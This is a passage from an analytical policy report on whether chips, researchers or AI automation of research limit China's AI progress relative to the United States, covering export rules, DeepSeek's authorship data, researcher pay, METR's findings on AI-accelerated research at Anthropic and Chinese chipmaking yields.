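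The rule is not a complete ban, because the Commerce Department will consider licence applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the recipient is a qualifying American-owned company.

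### The first weeks

Tencent gave the most detailed account of the effects. Its president, Martin Lau, told analysts on 18 November that the rule would affect training of its Hunyuan models and probably delay the next one. Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, expected no substantial harm to the cloud business. He said Tencent's models could now serve customers on a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips (The Straits Times, *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*).

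Losing rented chips mainly threatens the training of models, whereas losing the H20 in 2025 mainly hurt running them. An education entrepreneur quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* expected little effect on companies that build applications, because few of them train their own models.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years, and that it would increasingly train Qwen on chips from its own subsidiary. Alibaba and Tencent also seem to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips. Z.ai has nothing comparable to fall back on. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, citing Reuters, says Z.ai has reportedly delayed its planned releases. Data centres elsewhere in Asia have capacity they can't fill, which is good evidence that the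 rule is keeping chips from customers who want them.

All of this evidence concerns plans. No Chinese lab has had time to train and release a large model under the new rule, so the rule can't yet have changed the measured lag. Tencent had only just released its latest model, Hy4, and would not have been expected to replace it within weeks. In August 2025 Tencent had said it had enough chips to train models for several years, so its estimates of how many chips it needs have not been very stable.

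Tom's Hardware expects China's lag to grow from between three and six months to as many as nine. Before the rule existed, the lag on private tests was already eight to ten months, so a nine-month lag measured in 2027 might only reflect harder tests.

### Distillation, money and changed tests

Chinese labs also face a new obstacle, because American companies are trying to stop distillation, in which a weaker lab trains on a stronger model's answers. The weaker lab gets worked solutions without running the experiments behind them, which saves researchers' time as well as compute. American companies say Chinese labs have done this on a large scale, and several leading Chinese labs deny it. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, weeks before the licence rule. Companies also increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which would be the most useful part to copy.

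If distillation contributed a lot, these defences alone would widen the lag, even for a lab with plenty of chips. A lab that can no longer copy answers also needs more research compute to find its own, so the defences and the compute restrictions probably reinforce each other. It is hard to say how much distillation contributed, because the companies that could measure it are parties to the dispute.

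A shortage of money is the other rival explanation. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, listed access to large-scale compute and capital among the constraints on Chinese AI. Mint reported that the Swiss bank UBS estimated the 2025 capital spending of China's internet leaders at about $57 billion, a tenth of their American peers'. But Chinese companies may have spent little either because they lacked money or because export controls left them little worth buying.

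Tencent's accounts support the second reading, at least for Tencent. It spent 166 billion yuan on capital equipment in the first nine months of 2026, about twice as much as in the whole of 2025. The Chinese newsletter 卫夕指北 (2026) reports in *小微日活3000万* that Tencent went from net cash of 58.2 billion yuan to net debt of 13.7 billion in a single quarter to buy computing power. Its free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan but would have been plus 16.9 billion without advance payments, which implies that it paid about 86 billion in advance. After the rule came out, some of its prepaid computing contracts fell through, so Tencent did not get those chips even though it had found the money for them.

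The smaller labs, by contrast, may be limited by money as well as chips. Zhipu and MiniMax raised just over $1 billion between them when they listed their shares in January, about a fiftieth of what OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026. Even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, they could not have bought a frontier lab's supply. They also need new models to attract new investors, as Hindustan Times notes, so a chip shortage that delays a release can also leave them short of money.

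The tests have also changed. In June 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 scored about 17 percent higher than GLM-5.2, then the best Chinese model, on an index run by the research firm Artificial Analysis. By late November the lead had grown to 38 percent, with Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. Between those dates Artificial Analysis revised the index, and Chinese models did worse on some of the added tests, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. American models also improved. The licence rule can't explain the wider gap, because Moonshot must have trained its model before the rule took effect.

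Keeping the same tests forever would not solve the problem. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark suits a particular era of AI. Once the leaders score close to 100 percent, followers catch up on the test while the leaders improve at things it doesn't measure.

### What evidence from 2027 would help?

Chinese labs may not have lost compute overall, since the US government may grant export licences and middlemen may find capacity in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. If total compute kept growing, a steady lag in 2027 would not show how much compute matters. Traces of particular chips, such as Blackwell, in published models could show what hardware the labs used for training.

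Timing would also help identify the cause of any change in the lag. Data centres with Chinese clients have until mid-February to get a licence, and a new training run takes perhaps three months. The rule should therefore start to affect finished models from about May 2027, though labs that lost their contracts at once could be affected somewhat sooner. If the lag jumps in January, stronger distillation defences, new tests or an unusually good American model are more likely causes than the rule.

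Comparing labs could help show whether a shortage of chips or of money is holding them back. If the small labs fall behind while Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance don't, either could be the cause, because the large companies have more cash and more chips in stock. A small lab that raised several billion dollars and still couldn't train a larger model would be better evidence that chips are the problem. So would a recovery after Beijing let in the H200s from Hong Kong, provided that the defences against distillation stayed as strong as before.

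Comparing Chinese labs that have large chip stockpiles with those that have none could isolate the effect of distillation. If both groups fall behind equally, chips are probably not the reason. A second possible comparison is with developers of open-weight models outside China, who can buy chips freely but face the same defences against distillation. However, some of them may never have relied on distillation.

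Changes in the indices are the easiest to check, because an analyst can run the 2026 models on the 2027 tests and see whether the gap between those models widens too. A repeat of CAISI's evaluation with its private tests would probably be the most informative single result. If it still showed a lag of about eight months at the end of 2027, after a real and lasting fall in Chinese compute, researchers would have made up for much more of the shortage than would be expected if compute were the binding constraint.

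## Is a shortage of researchers holding back China or anyone else?

Chinese labs could be short of experienced researchers as well as chips, and either shortage would make their models fall behind. The most detailed evidence about their researchers concerns DeepSeek, which names its staff on its technical papers.

### Who writes DeepSeek's papers?

Johnston and Zegart looked up each author in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers that records authors' institutions. This gave them a rough history of where each person had studied and worked, and how often other researchers had cited them. Their first round, in April 2025, covered five papers, ending with R1. Their June 2026 update, published through Stanford's Hoover Institution, added V3.2 and V4.

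| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Of these, only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Of these, ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Authors who appear on every paper | 31 | 31 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

In the second round, 85 authors had no known affiliation, so the share who had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions could be from 41 to 65 percent. It is probably in the upper half of that range. In the first round, the ten people who had a profile but no affiliation averaged 4.4 publications, so they were probably junior and had had little time to go abroad.

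These figures suggest a deep domestic supply of researchers. DeepSeek's author list grew by 133 names in about fifteen months, even though Johnston and Zegart used a stricter rule for inclusion in the second count. In the first count, 21 authors had links to Peking University, 16 to Tsinghua, and 53 to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes. Of the 49 who had an American affiliation, 31 had held it for only one year. If this is right, closing American universities to Chinese students would have done little to stop DeepSeek from finding staff, and trying to contain expertise looks close to futile.

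But the same data could mean that DeepSeek depends on a few people. The 31 who appear on every paper make up less than 9 percent of the authors, and only ten of them have had wholly Chinese careers. The R1 paper names 18 core contributors out of 194. Four of those 18 were also the only core contributors to an earlier DeepSeek coding model. The 80 authors with an American affiliation are the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. If so, a rival government could do a lot of damage by hiring away a few dozen people, however many graduates Chinese universities produce.

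### What the publication records can't show

DeepSeek researchers' citation counts are partly a result of the company's success, so they are a poor guide to its causes. Each citation of the R1 paper counts for everyone named on it. Johnston and Zegart put the core group's median citation count at about 1,200 in 2026, up from roughly 700, although their first paper gave the earlier figure as 501. They accept that the rise partly reflects how quickly the field took up DeepSeek's 2025 work.

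They also used citations to argue that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than the press had assumed. The core group had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the 265 people credited on a report on OpenAI's o1. But that compares DeepSeek's most established people with everyone on OpenAI's list, and the median for all DeepSeek authors was 249.

An author list doesn't show who had the important ideas either. The V3 report lists 197 authors, including about 30 people who labelled data and 17 who worked on business and compliance. Appearing on all seven papers mainly shows that someone joined early and stayed, so a newcomer who solved the hardest problem in V4 would count as a peripheral author. One of the 31 people on all seven papers worked partly on data labelling.

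OpenAlex also often fails to distinguish between people. OpenAlex's *Disambiguation* lists two known errors, merging several people into one profile and splitting one person across several. Chinese names are especially difficult because many different names look the same in the Latin alphabet. Shi, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Research on the Applicability of Author Identifiers in Scientific Paper Databases*, checked several databases against the true publication lists of 825 Chinese scientists. OpenAlex scored 51.2 percent for accuracy, the lowest of those tested, while the commercial database Scopus scored 85.2 percent. Shi and colleagues searched OpenAlex by full name, which returned a huge number of candidate profiles, so choosing each profile by hand might give better results.

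Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, found one author name, Zhang Zhiguo, listed with three unrelated sets of institutions, probably those of three different people. In information technology and electronics, OpenAlex found more than 90 percent of the papers that scholars had written. In a field like DeepSeek's, then, the greater risk is probably that a profile includes someone else's work.

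Johnston and Zegart's results show several signs of this. They list Boston Children's Hospital as the current affiliation of one DeepSeek author, and Pfizer and a fuel-cell manufacturer among the past employers. They record Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as moving back and forth between China and the United States, although he earned both his degrees at Zhejiang University in China. Liang said that the people behind V2, the model before V3, were all local and that none had returned from overseas, according to Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war*.

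The core group has the same problem. In the first round, 14 of the 28 core members with known affiliations had never been at an institution outside China, but in the second the number fell to ten. The group had 31 members in both rounds, and anyone who appears on all seven papers also appears on the first five, so they should be the same people. A few may have gone abroad between rounds, but changes in how OpenAlex matched their names seem more likely.

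If OpenAlex confused a DeepSeek engineer who has never left China with a doctor of the same name in Boston, the engineer would gain an American affiliation and all the doctor's citations. Such merging errors make the staff look more international than they are, and could by themselves make the group with American ties look the most cited. The domestic share is therefore probably higher than 54 percent, and the finding about the 80 is less reliable than it looks.

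The study also can't measure how well the United States keeps the people it trains, because everyone in the sample had worked on a Chinese company's papers. Johnston and Zegart report that 70 percent of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China, and they treat this as a US failure to retain talent. But a Chinese student who took a doctorate at Stanford and then joined OpenAI would not be in the data.

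### What happened when core members left

DeepSeek has since lost some of its core staff, which is a rough test of how much it depended on them. The V4 report marks ten of its nearly 300 research and engineering contributors as having left, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026). At least five of the company's main researchers have left since mid-2025, including people who worked on reasoning and on the base models. One was Guo Daya, a core contributor to R1 and the earlier coding model.

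DeepSeek still finished V4, which its engineers estimated was three to six months behind the best models, about as far behind as R1 had been. This suggests that the company could replace the people who left, at least for one model, but the evidence is weak because they may have done most of their work on V4 before leaving. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations judged that V4 was not competitive with the leading American models, and took this as a sign that export controls were working. The loss of experienced people could also have contributed to the gap.

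The departures probably did little harm to China as a whole. KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures* says the five went to Tencent, Xiaomi, ByteDance and DeepRoute.ai, all Chinese companies. Their moves may even have helped China by spreading DeepSeek's unpublished methods to companies with more money and chips. To slow China down through such departures, a foreign government would have to get these people out of the country, or at least out of AI.

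### Meta had chips and still fell behind

If experienced researchers are the scarce input, developers with plenty of chips but too few of them should do badly. Meta looked like such a developer in 2025. It was among the world's largest buyers of AI chips, and its Llama 2 had been one of the strongest open-weight models of 2023. But Llama 4, released in April 2025, had a lukewarm reception, and SemiAnalysis called Behemoth, the largest version, an "epic fail".

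Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded in June by setting up a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and naming 11 leading researchers who had joined from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Fortune (2025). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said it felt as if someone were "breaking into our home". Zuckerberg knew better than any outsider how many chips Meta had, so his willingness to spend heavily on researchers is some evidence that he thought they were scarcer than chips.

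But he was also buying much more computing power. SemiAnalysis reported that Meta was building multi-billion-dollar clusters in tents to save time, and expected its training compute to rival OpenAI's. It described Meta as going from "GPU-poor" to extremely rich in chips per researcher. If that is right, the people who built Llama 4 had been short of compute even though Meta owned a lot of it. A company's total number of chips is a poor guide to how many its AI researchers can use, and the same is true of a country's.

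Strategy, management and data are other possible explanations. SemiAnalysis contrasts Meta with companies such as OpenAI, whose main business is AI. Meta had mostly used AI to improve its existing products, for example by choosing better advertisements, so building the best general-purpose model may not have been its priority. The largest payment of the campaign was $14.3 billion for a deal with Scale AI, which prepares training data, and the deal brought in Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new division. That is far more than any reported pay package for one person, and it bought leadership and data expertise more than it bought famous researchers.

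Meta released Muse Spark, its first model under Wang, in April 2026, about ten months after the division was formed. By then the company had changed its researchers, managers and clusters, so nobody outside can tell how much the new researchers contributed. Meta's experience shows that buying chips is not enough to keep a developer at the frontier, but it doesn't show that researchers were what Meta lacked.

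### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates comes closer to the case of a country that can get chips but has few people who have trained large models. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a government-funded research centre in Abu Dhabi, rented up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s from Amazon to train Falcon 180B, then the largest open-weight model. It had 180 billion parameters and learned from 3.5 trillion tokens. Meta had released the largest Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, two months earlier. Falcon therefore took about

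(180 × 3.5) ÷ (70 × 2) = 4.5

times as much training compute, yet it scored only slightly better on standard tests. This suggests that the institute had weaker methods than Meta, which more experienced researchers might have improved. Data could also explain the result, since Falcon learned mostly from web pages and saw little computer code. But deciding what a model should learn from is a large part of the expertise.

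The Gulf's chip supply has since grown much faster than its record in building models. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The Falcon models of that year had at most 34 billion parameters, and a university in Abu Dhabi made its reasoning model, K2 Think, by further training Alibaba's Qwen. A shortage of researchers would produce this pattern, but so would a decision to build small, cheap models and rent the chips to others. Much of the planned capacity in the Emirates is for American companies. K2 Think also shows that a country with few experts can build on another developer's published model, which takes fewer experts than starting from nothing.

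### What the pay of star researchers shows

Pay for leading researchers is the most striking sign that they are scarce. By July 2025 Meta had reportedly offered some of them up to $300 million over four years, and Bloomberg reported a $200 million package for Ruoming Pang, who had worked at Apple (Fortune, 2025). *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* notes that a Meta spokesman called the reports of $300 million packages false. There is less doubt that pay has risen. Meta's rivals hired people from Meta and from each other, and *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* describes the resulting pay as unprecedented.

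Chinese companies also compete for individual researchers, though they offer less money. *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026) cites a Chinese report that Guo Daya's pay at ByteDance could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of his stock options. A vice-president at Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video business, denied the report the same day and said everyone on the team was on a standard pay structure (Yicai Global, 2026). UBTech, a Chinese robot maker, has offered $18 million for an AI scientist.

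Such sums are compatible with a good supply of able researchers, because a star's pay depends on the difference between the best candidate and the next best. Suppose that a lab spends $4.1 billion a year on research compute, roughly what Anthropic spent in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. It needs one person to decide which experiments to run. The best candidate would make the compute 3 percent more productive, which is worth $123 million a year. Dozens of others would manage 2 percent, worth $82 million, and would take the job for $1 million. Hiring one of them leaves the lab $81 million better off, so it can pay the best candidate up to

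123 − 81 = $42 million a year.

The lab in this example has no shortage of good candidates, and losing the best one would reduce its research productivity by 1 percent. The salary is high because the compute budget is large. With a tenth of the compute, the two candidates would be worth $12.3 million and $8.2 million, and the best could ask for at most $5.1 million. This may partly explain why reported pay is so much lower in China. A Meta package of $300 million over four years comes to $75 million a year, about five times the disputed figure for Guo. Chinese companies also have less money, so the comparison is only suggestive.

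The example assumes that the second-best candidate is nearly as good as the best. If only a handful of people can lead a frontier training run, and none of the others would manage even 1 percent, then high pay indicates a real shortage. We can't distinguish the two cases from top salaries alone. It would help to know what ordinary researchers earn, since a general shortage would raise their pay too. *Star Google AI Researcher Shazeer Joins OpenAI* (Woo and Efrati, 2026) reports the movements of one of the most expensive stars. The same outlet, The Information, described a line of young AI PhDs waiting to talk to OpenAI at a conference in Seoul. The line doesn't prove that the applicants are good enough, but it suggests that the scarcity is concentrated at the top.

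Noam Shazeer, the star in question, also shows why a researcher may be worth more to a company than to a country. He co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. Google brought him back in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal with his startup, Character.AI, and lost him to OpenAI less than two years later. Yet DeepSeek could build on the Transformer without hiring him, because Google had published it. His employers were paying for his future ideas and his knowledge of unpublished work, and those are all a rival country would lack without him.

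Liang seems to have seen China's position similarly. In the interview in which he described the V2 team as local, he conceded that the world's top 50 people might not be in China, but added that "maybe we can create such people ourselves." DeepSeek's later record partly supports him. It found well over a hundred more contributors while it put off work on images and other media for lack of computing power and cash, so the number of able researchers was probably not its main constraint. A shortage of exceptional researchers is harder to rule out, because nobody can know what ideas DeepSeek would have had with different people.

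## Does AI that does research make human researchers less important?

A lab can now add research labour by giving tasks to AI systems as well as by hiring, and the number of AI systems it can run depends on its chips. If AI can do a researcher's work, more compute can partly make up for a shortage of researchers.

### Counting AI workers

Whitfill and Wu write a lab's total research labour, once such an AI exists, as

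L = H + AK ÷ c.

H is the number of human researchers, and AK ÷ c is the number of AI workers the lab can run. K here means inference compute, c is the compute one AI worker needs, and A is the quality of the lab's algorithms, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI workers. If a lab uses a tenth of its inference compute for research and the rest for customers, c is ten times as large.

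Suppose a leader and a rival each have 1,000 human researchers and equally good algorithms, but the rival has a fifth of the leader's inference compute. When the leader can run 1,000 AI workers, the rival can run 200, so it has 1,200 ÷ 2,000 = 60 percent of the leader's labour. When the leader can run 10,000, the rival can run 2,000, and its labour falls to 3,000 ÷ 11,000 = 27 percent of the leader's.

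| Leader's AI workers | Rival's AI workers | Rival's labour as a share of the leader's | Labour the rival loses if half its researchers leave | Labour it loses if half its inference compute goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 60% | 42% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 27% | 17% | 33% |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 21% | 2% | 48% |

As AI workers come to outnumber human researchers, the gap in research labour between a state and its rival approaches the gap in compute, because AI workers run on chips. Chip controls then reduce the rival's research workforce as well as its experiments, while hiring away its human researchers achieves little. The two measures do equal damage when the rival has as many AI workers as human researchers.

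The rival may do worse than this, because research competes with customers for inference compute. Demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If the rival can spare only half as large a share of its inference compute for research as the leader can, it has a tenth as many AI workers. Its labour in the third row would then be 18 percent of the leader's, which is less than its share of compute.

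All of this assumes that an AI worker is a perfect substitute for a human researcher.

### How much research AI was doing by late 2026

According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divides its model research and development into 378 task categories, weights each by the staff time spent on it, and rates how far AI has automated it. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude models led 26 percent of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and published only overall shares, so outsiders cannot check which tasks it counted.

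OpenAI said in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. In July it had reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. That increase measures OpenAI's use of AI workers, not how much they discover.

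The companies' measures are self-reported, and an independent trial of more open-ended work was less encouraging. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute, and the researchers who had written the original papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the graders rejected both of the agents' papers. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders may have preferred their own answers.

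AI that can't do research alone can still make researchers faster. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, but the company didn't think AI had doubled its overall pace, which it estimated would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed that estimate and guessed that a fivefold speed-up of research labour would be enough to double the pace.

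The evidence had changed by November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that the company's capability scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

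The estimate is less firm than the interval suggests. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

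Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The company's own figures aren't always too high. METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

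Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that is right, 12 times the labour gave about twice the pace of progress. Labour would then have only about a quarter of the weight in producing progress (12^0.26 ≈ 1.9), which is at the low end of what the labs' spending suggests. But the 12 comes from informal polls and interviews and is probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to twofold gain in the value of their work. If the true gain at Anthropic were fourfold, labour's weight would be nearly a half.

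### While some tasks still need people

Tadepalli's model allows for research tasks that AI cannot do. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the output per unit of compute on those tasks. Raising efficiency alone eventually stops helping because people still have to do the remaining tasks, while raising capability alone spreads the same compute over more tasks.

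Let X be the number of AI workers and α the share of tasks they can do. Human and AI labour simply add up, as in Whitfill and Wu's equation, only once α reaches X ÷ (H + X). For a leader with 1,000 researchers and 10,000 AI workers, that is 91 percent of all tasks. Below that point, research capacity is

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where σ describes how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. Tadepalli's main estimate is 0.61. Applied to the earlier example, with 10,000 AI workers against 2,000, the formula gives these results:

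| Share of research tasks AI can do | Rival's research capacity as a share of the leader's | Capacity lost if half the rival's researchers leave | Capacity lost if half its inference compute goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94% | 48% | 5% |
| 50% | 64% | 37% | 27% |
| 90% | 27% | 17% | 33% |

As long as many tasks need people, the leader can't make full use of its extra AI workers, and the rival stays close behind. AI also makes each of the rival's researchers more productive, so when AI can do half the tasks, losing 500 researchers reduces the rival's capacity as much as losing 1,000 would without AI. In the next few years, AI could therefore strengthen the case for containment policies aimed at researchers, especially those who choose what to work on.

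The trial by Kirgis and colleagues suggests that open-ended questions are among the tasks that still need people. According to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). But judgment about research may not remain a human speciality. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, versus 50 percent for the company's 2025 models.

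How long this period lasts depends on how fast AI takes over the remaining tasks. Tadepalli estimates this using METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50 percent success rate. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. At that rate, AI would go from doing half of all research tasks to doing 90 percent in about eight months. Under Tadepalli's most cautious assumption about what share of research consists of very long tasks, it would take 19 months.

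These times are probably too short. They are based on 96 tasks whose length METR could measure, unlike the questions the agents failed on in the NeurIPS trial. But even a few years is not long for a policy aimed at people, since visa rules and training programmes take years to change a workforce.

### AI workers need experiments too

Cunningham and colleagues list five inputs that could hold back AI research as AI gets better at it: human labour, compute for experiments, inference compute, data, and training compute. Three of the five are compute, so a state short of chips would reach several of these limits earlier than the leader, however good its AI workers are.

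Suppose the rival also has a fifth of the leader's compute for experiments. Without AI workers, its research effort in the earlier example was 33 to 54 percent of the leader's, depending on how easily labour replaces compute. With 2,000 perfect AI workers against the leader's 10,000, it falls to 20 to 26 percent. How easily labour replaces compute now makes little difference to the rival's relative position, because the rival is short of both.

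How easily labour substitutes for compute still matters a great deal for what a government should withhold. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, which makes labour a poor substitute, losing half its researchers reduces this rival's research effort by about 1 percent, compared with 14 percent before it had AI workers. With the high estimate of 2.58, the reduction is 14 percent, compared with 38 percent before. If experiments are the main limit, containing researchers does little now and will do even less once the rival has AI workers.

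Training compute could be a harder limit. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them:

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where T is training compute. If T stops growing, capability can't rise above T², no matter how many AI workers are looking for better algorithms. This is a deliberately extreme version of the finding that the most important past improvements helped large models most. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that researchers may have found such methods because they were scaling up, in which case AI workers in a country short of chips might look for different ones.

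A rival's delay would become more serious if AI research began to accelerate by itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this requires each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index to make research at least 15 percent more productive. The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in April came with a rise of about 16 points, which is about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). That is below the threshold, even though the fourfold figure was probably an overestimate. The 12-fold gain claimed later would meet the threshold if the new internal model scored no more than about 18 points above the starting model, but Anthropic hasn't published the new model's score.

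Tadepalli's simulations produce a self-sustaining acceleration in 49 percent of cases, and slow gains in efficiency are the more likely obstacle. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability, and the model leaves out compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues think that if such an acceleration began, small differences in technical skill between countries could become large differences in power. The years just before it would then be the most important time to keep expertise from a rival, because a rival delayed by even a few months could find it very hard to catch up.

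### Open-weight models on a rival's own chips

A rival can get AI workers without recruiting anyone from a leading lab, by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own chips. In early 2026, the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. A state with chips but few experts gains the most. With 100 researchers and 2,000 AI workers, it would have 70 percent as much labour as the rival in the example, which has 1,000 researchers and also 2,000 AI workers. If AI workers become good enough to replace researchers, keeping experts away from such a state will no longer hold it back much.

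For now, the leading labs have better AI workers than anyone can download. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released when METR wrote its assessment. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much harder to see from public models alone. A four-month lag between published models therefore understates how far a rival's AI workers trail those Anthropic's researchers use.

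The labs also have to learn how to use AI workers well. McCandlish said Anthropic withheld the details of what was driving its speed-up partly for commercial reasons and partly because they could give others "a roadmap" to go faster. An employee who has seen this work could take much of that knowledge to a new employer. A government that wants to contain expertise over the next few years would have reason to worry about such employees, even if they have never designed a model. But their knowledge would be of limited use to a rival without the chips to run many AI workers.

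## Can chip engineers relieve the compute shortage itself?

A rival that can't buy enough chips can try to make its own, which takes engineers as well as machines. Withholding expertise therefore partly overlaps with withholding chips, because keeping chipmaking know-how from China today also keeps chips from it some years later.

### Where China's chipmakers fall short

Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon with light. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, cost about $250 million each and come only from the Dutch company ASML, which has never sold one to a customer in China, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has to use older machines. It reached the 7-nanometre generation (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips) by splitting each complex pattern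 into several simpler exposures, as CSIS explains.

SMIC was also short of other machines. CSIS reports that by late 2024, SMIC's 7-nanometre plant had enough lithography equipment for roughly 42,500 wafers (the silicon discs that chips are made from) a month, but was producing only about 20,000. It lacked American tools for etching, depositing thin layers and inspecting the results.

Its yield, the share of chips that work properly, was low too. About 80 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips fit on a wafer, and CSIS's sources said only about 16, or 20 percent, were fully functional. In February 2025, the Financial Times put the yield at 40 percent, but CSIS's sources disputed that figure.

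In the simplest model of yield, defects fall on the wafer at random, so the share of good chips is

*Y* = e^(−*A* × *D*),

where *A* is the chip's area and *D* the number of defects per unit of area. The 910B measures 6.66 square centimetres, so a yield of 20 percent implies about 0.24 defects per square centimetre. Engineers who halved that number would raise the yield to 45 percent and get 36 good chips from each wafer instead of 16, without a single new machine.

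Reducing defects depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down. CSIS notes that engineers improve yields by experimenting and studying the output, so they learn slowly at a plant that produces little. But the shortage of inspection tools also held down SMIC's yield. Even a very good engineer has trouble fixing defects they can't detect, so know-how and tools are complements.

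Making high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips, requires similar skill. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory (DRAM), gets usable chips from only 20 to 30 percent of its output of HBM3E, a recent version. The market leader, SK Hynix of South Korea, manages about 70 percent, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. A moderate difference in skill at each layer can produce a gap this large. If a stack of eight chips works only when every layer does, a 20 percent yield means that each layer succeeds 82 percent of the time, and a 70 percent yield means 96 percent.

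### What the "U.S. persons" rule barred

The clearest attempt so far to withhold chipmaking expertise was part of the October 2022 export controls. Most export rules apply to goods, but this one applies to "U.S. persons", which includes American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live. From 12 October 2022 they needed a licence to ship any item to an advanced chip plant in China, to help someone else ship it, or to service it there, even if American export rules did not otherwise cover the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set a presumption that the government would refuse these licences, except for plants in China owned by American or allied companies.

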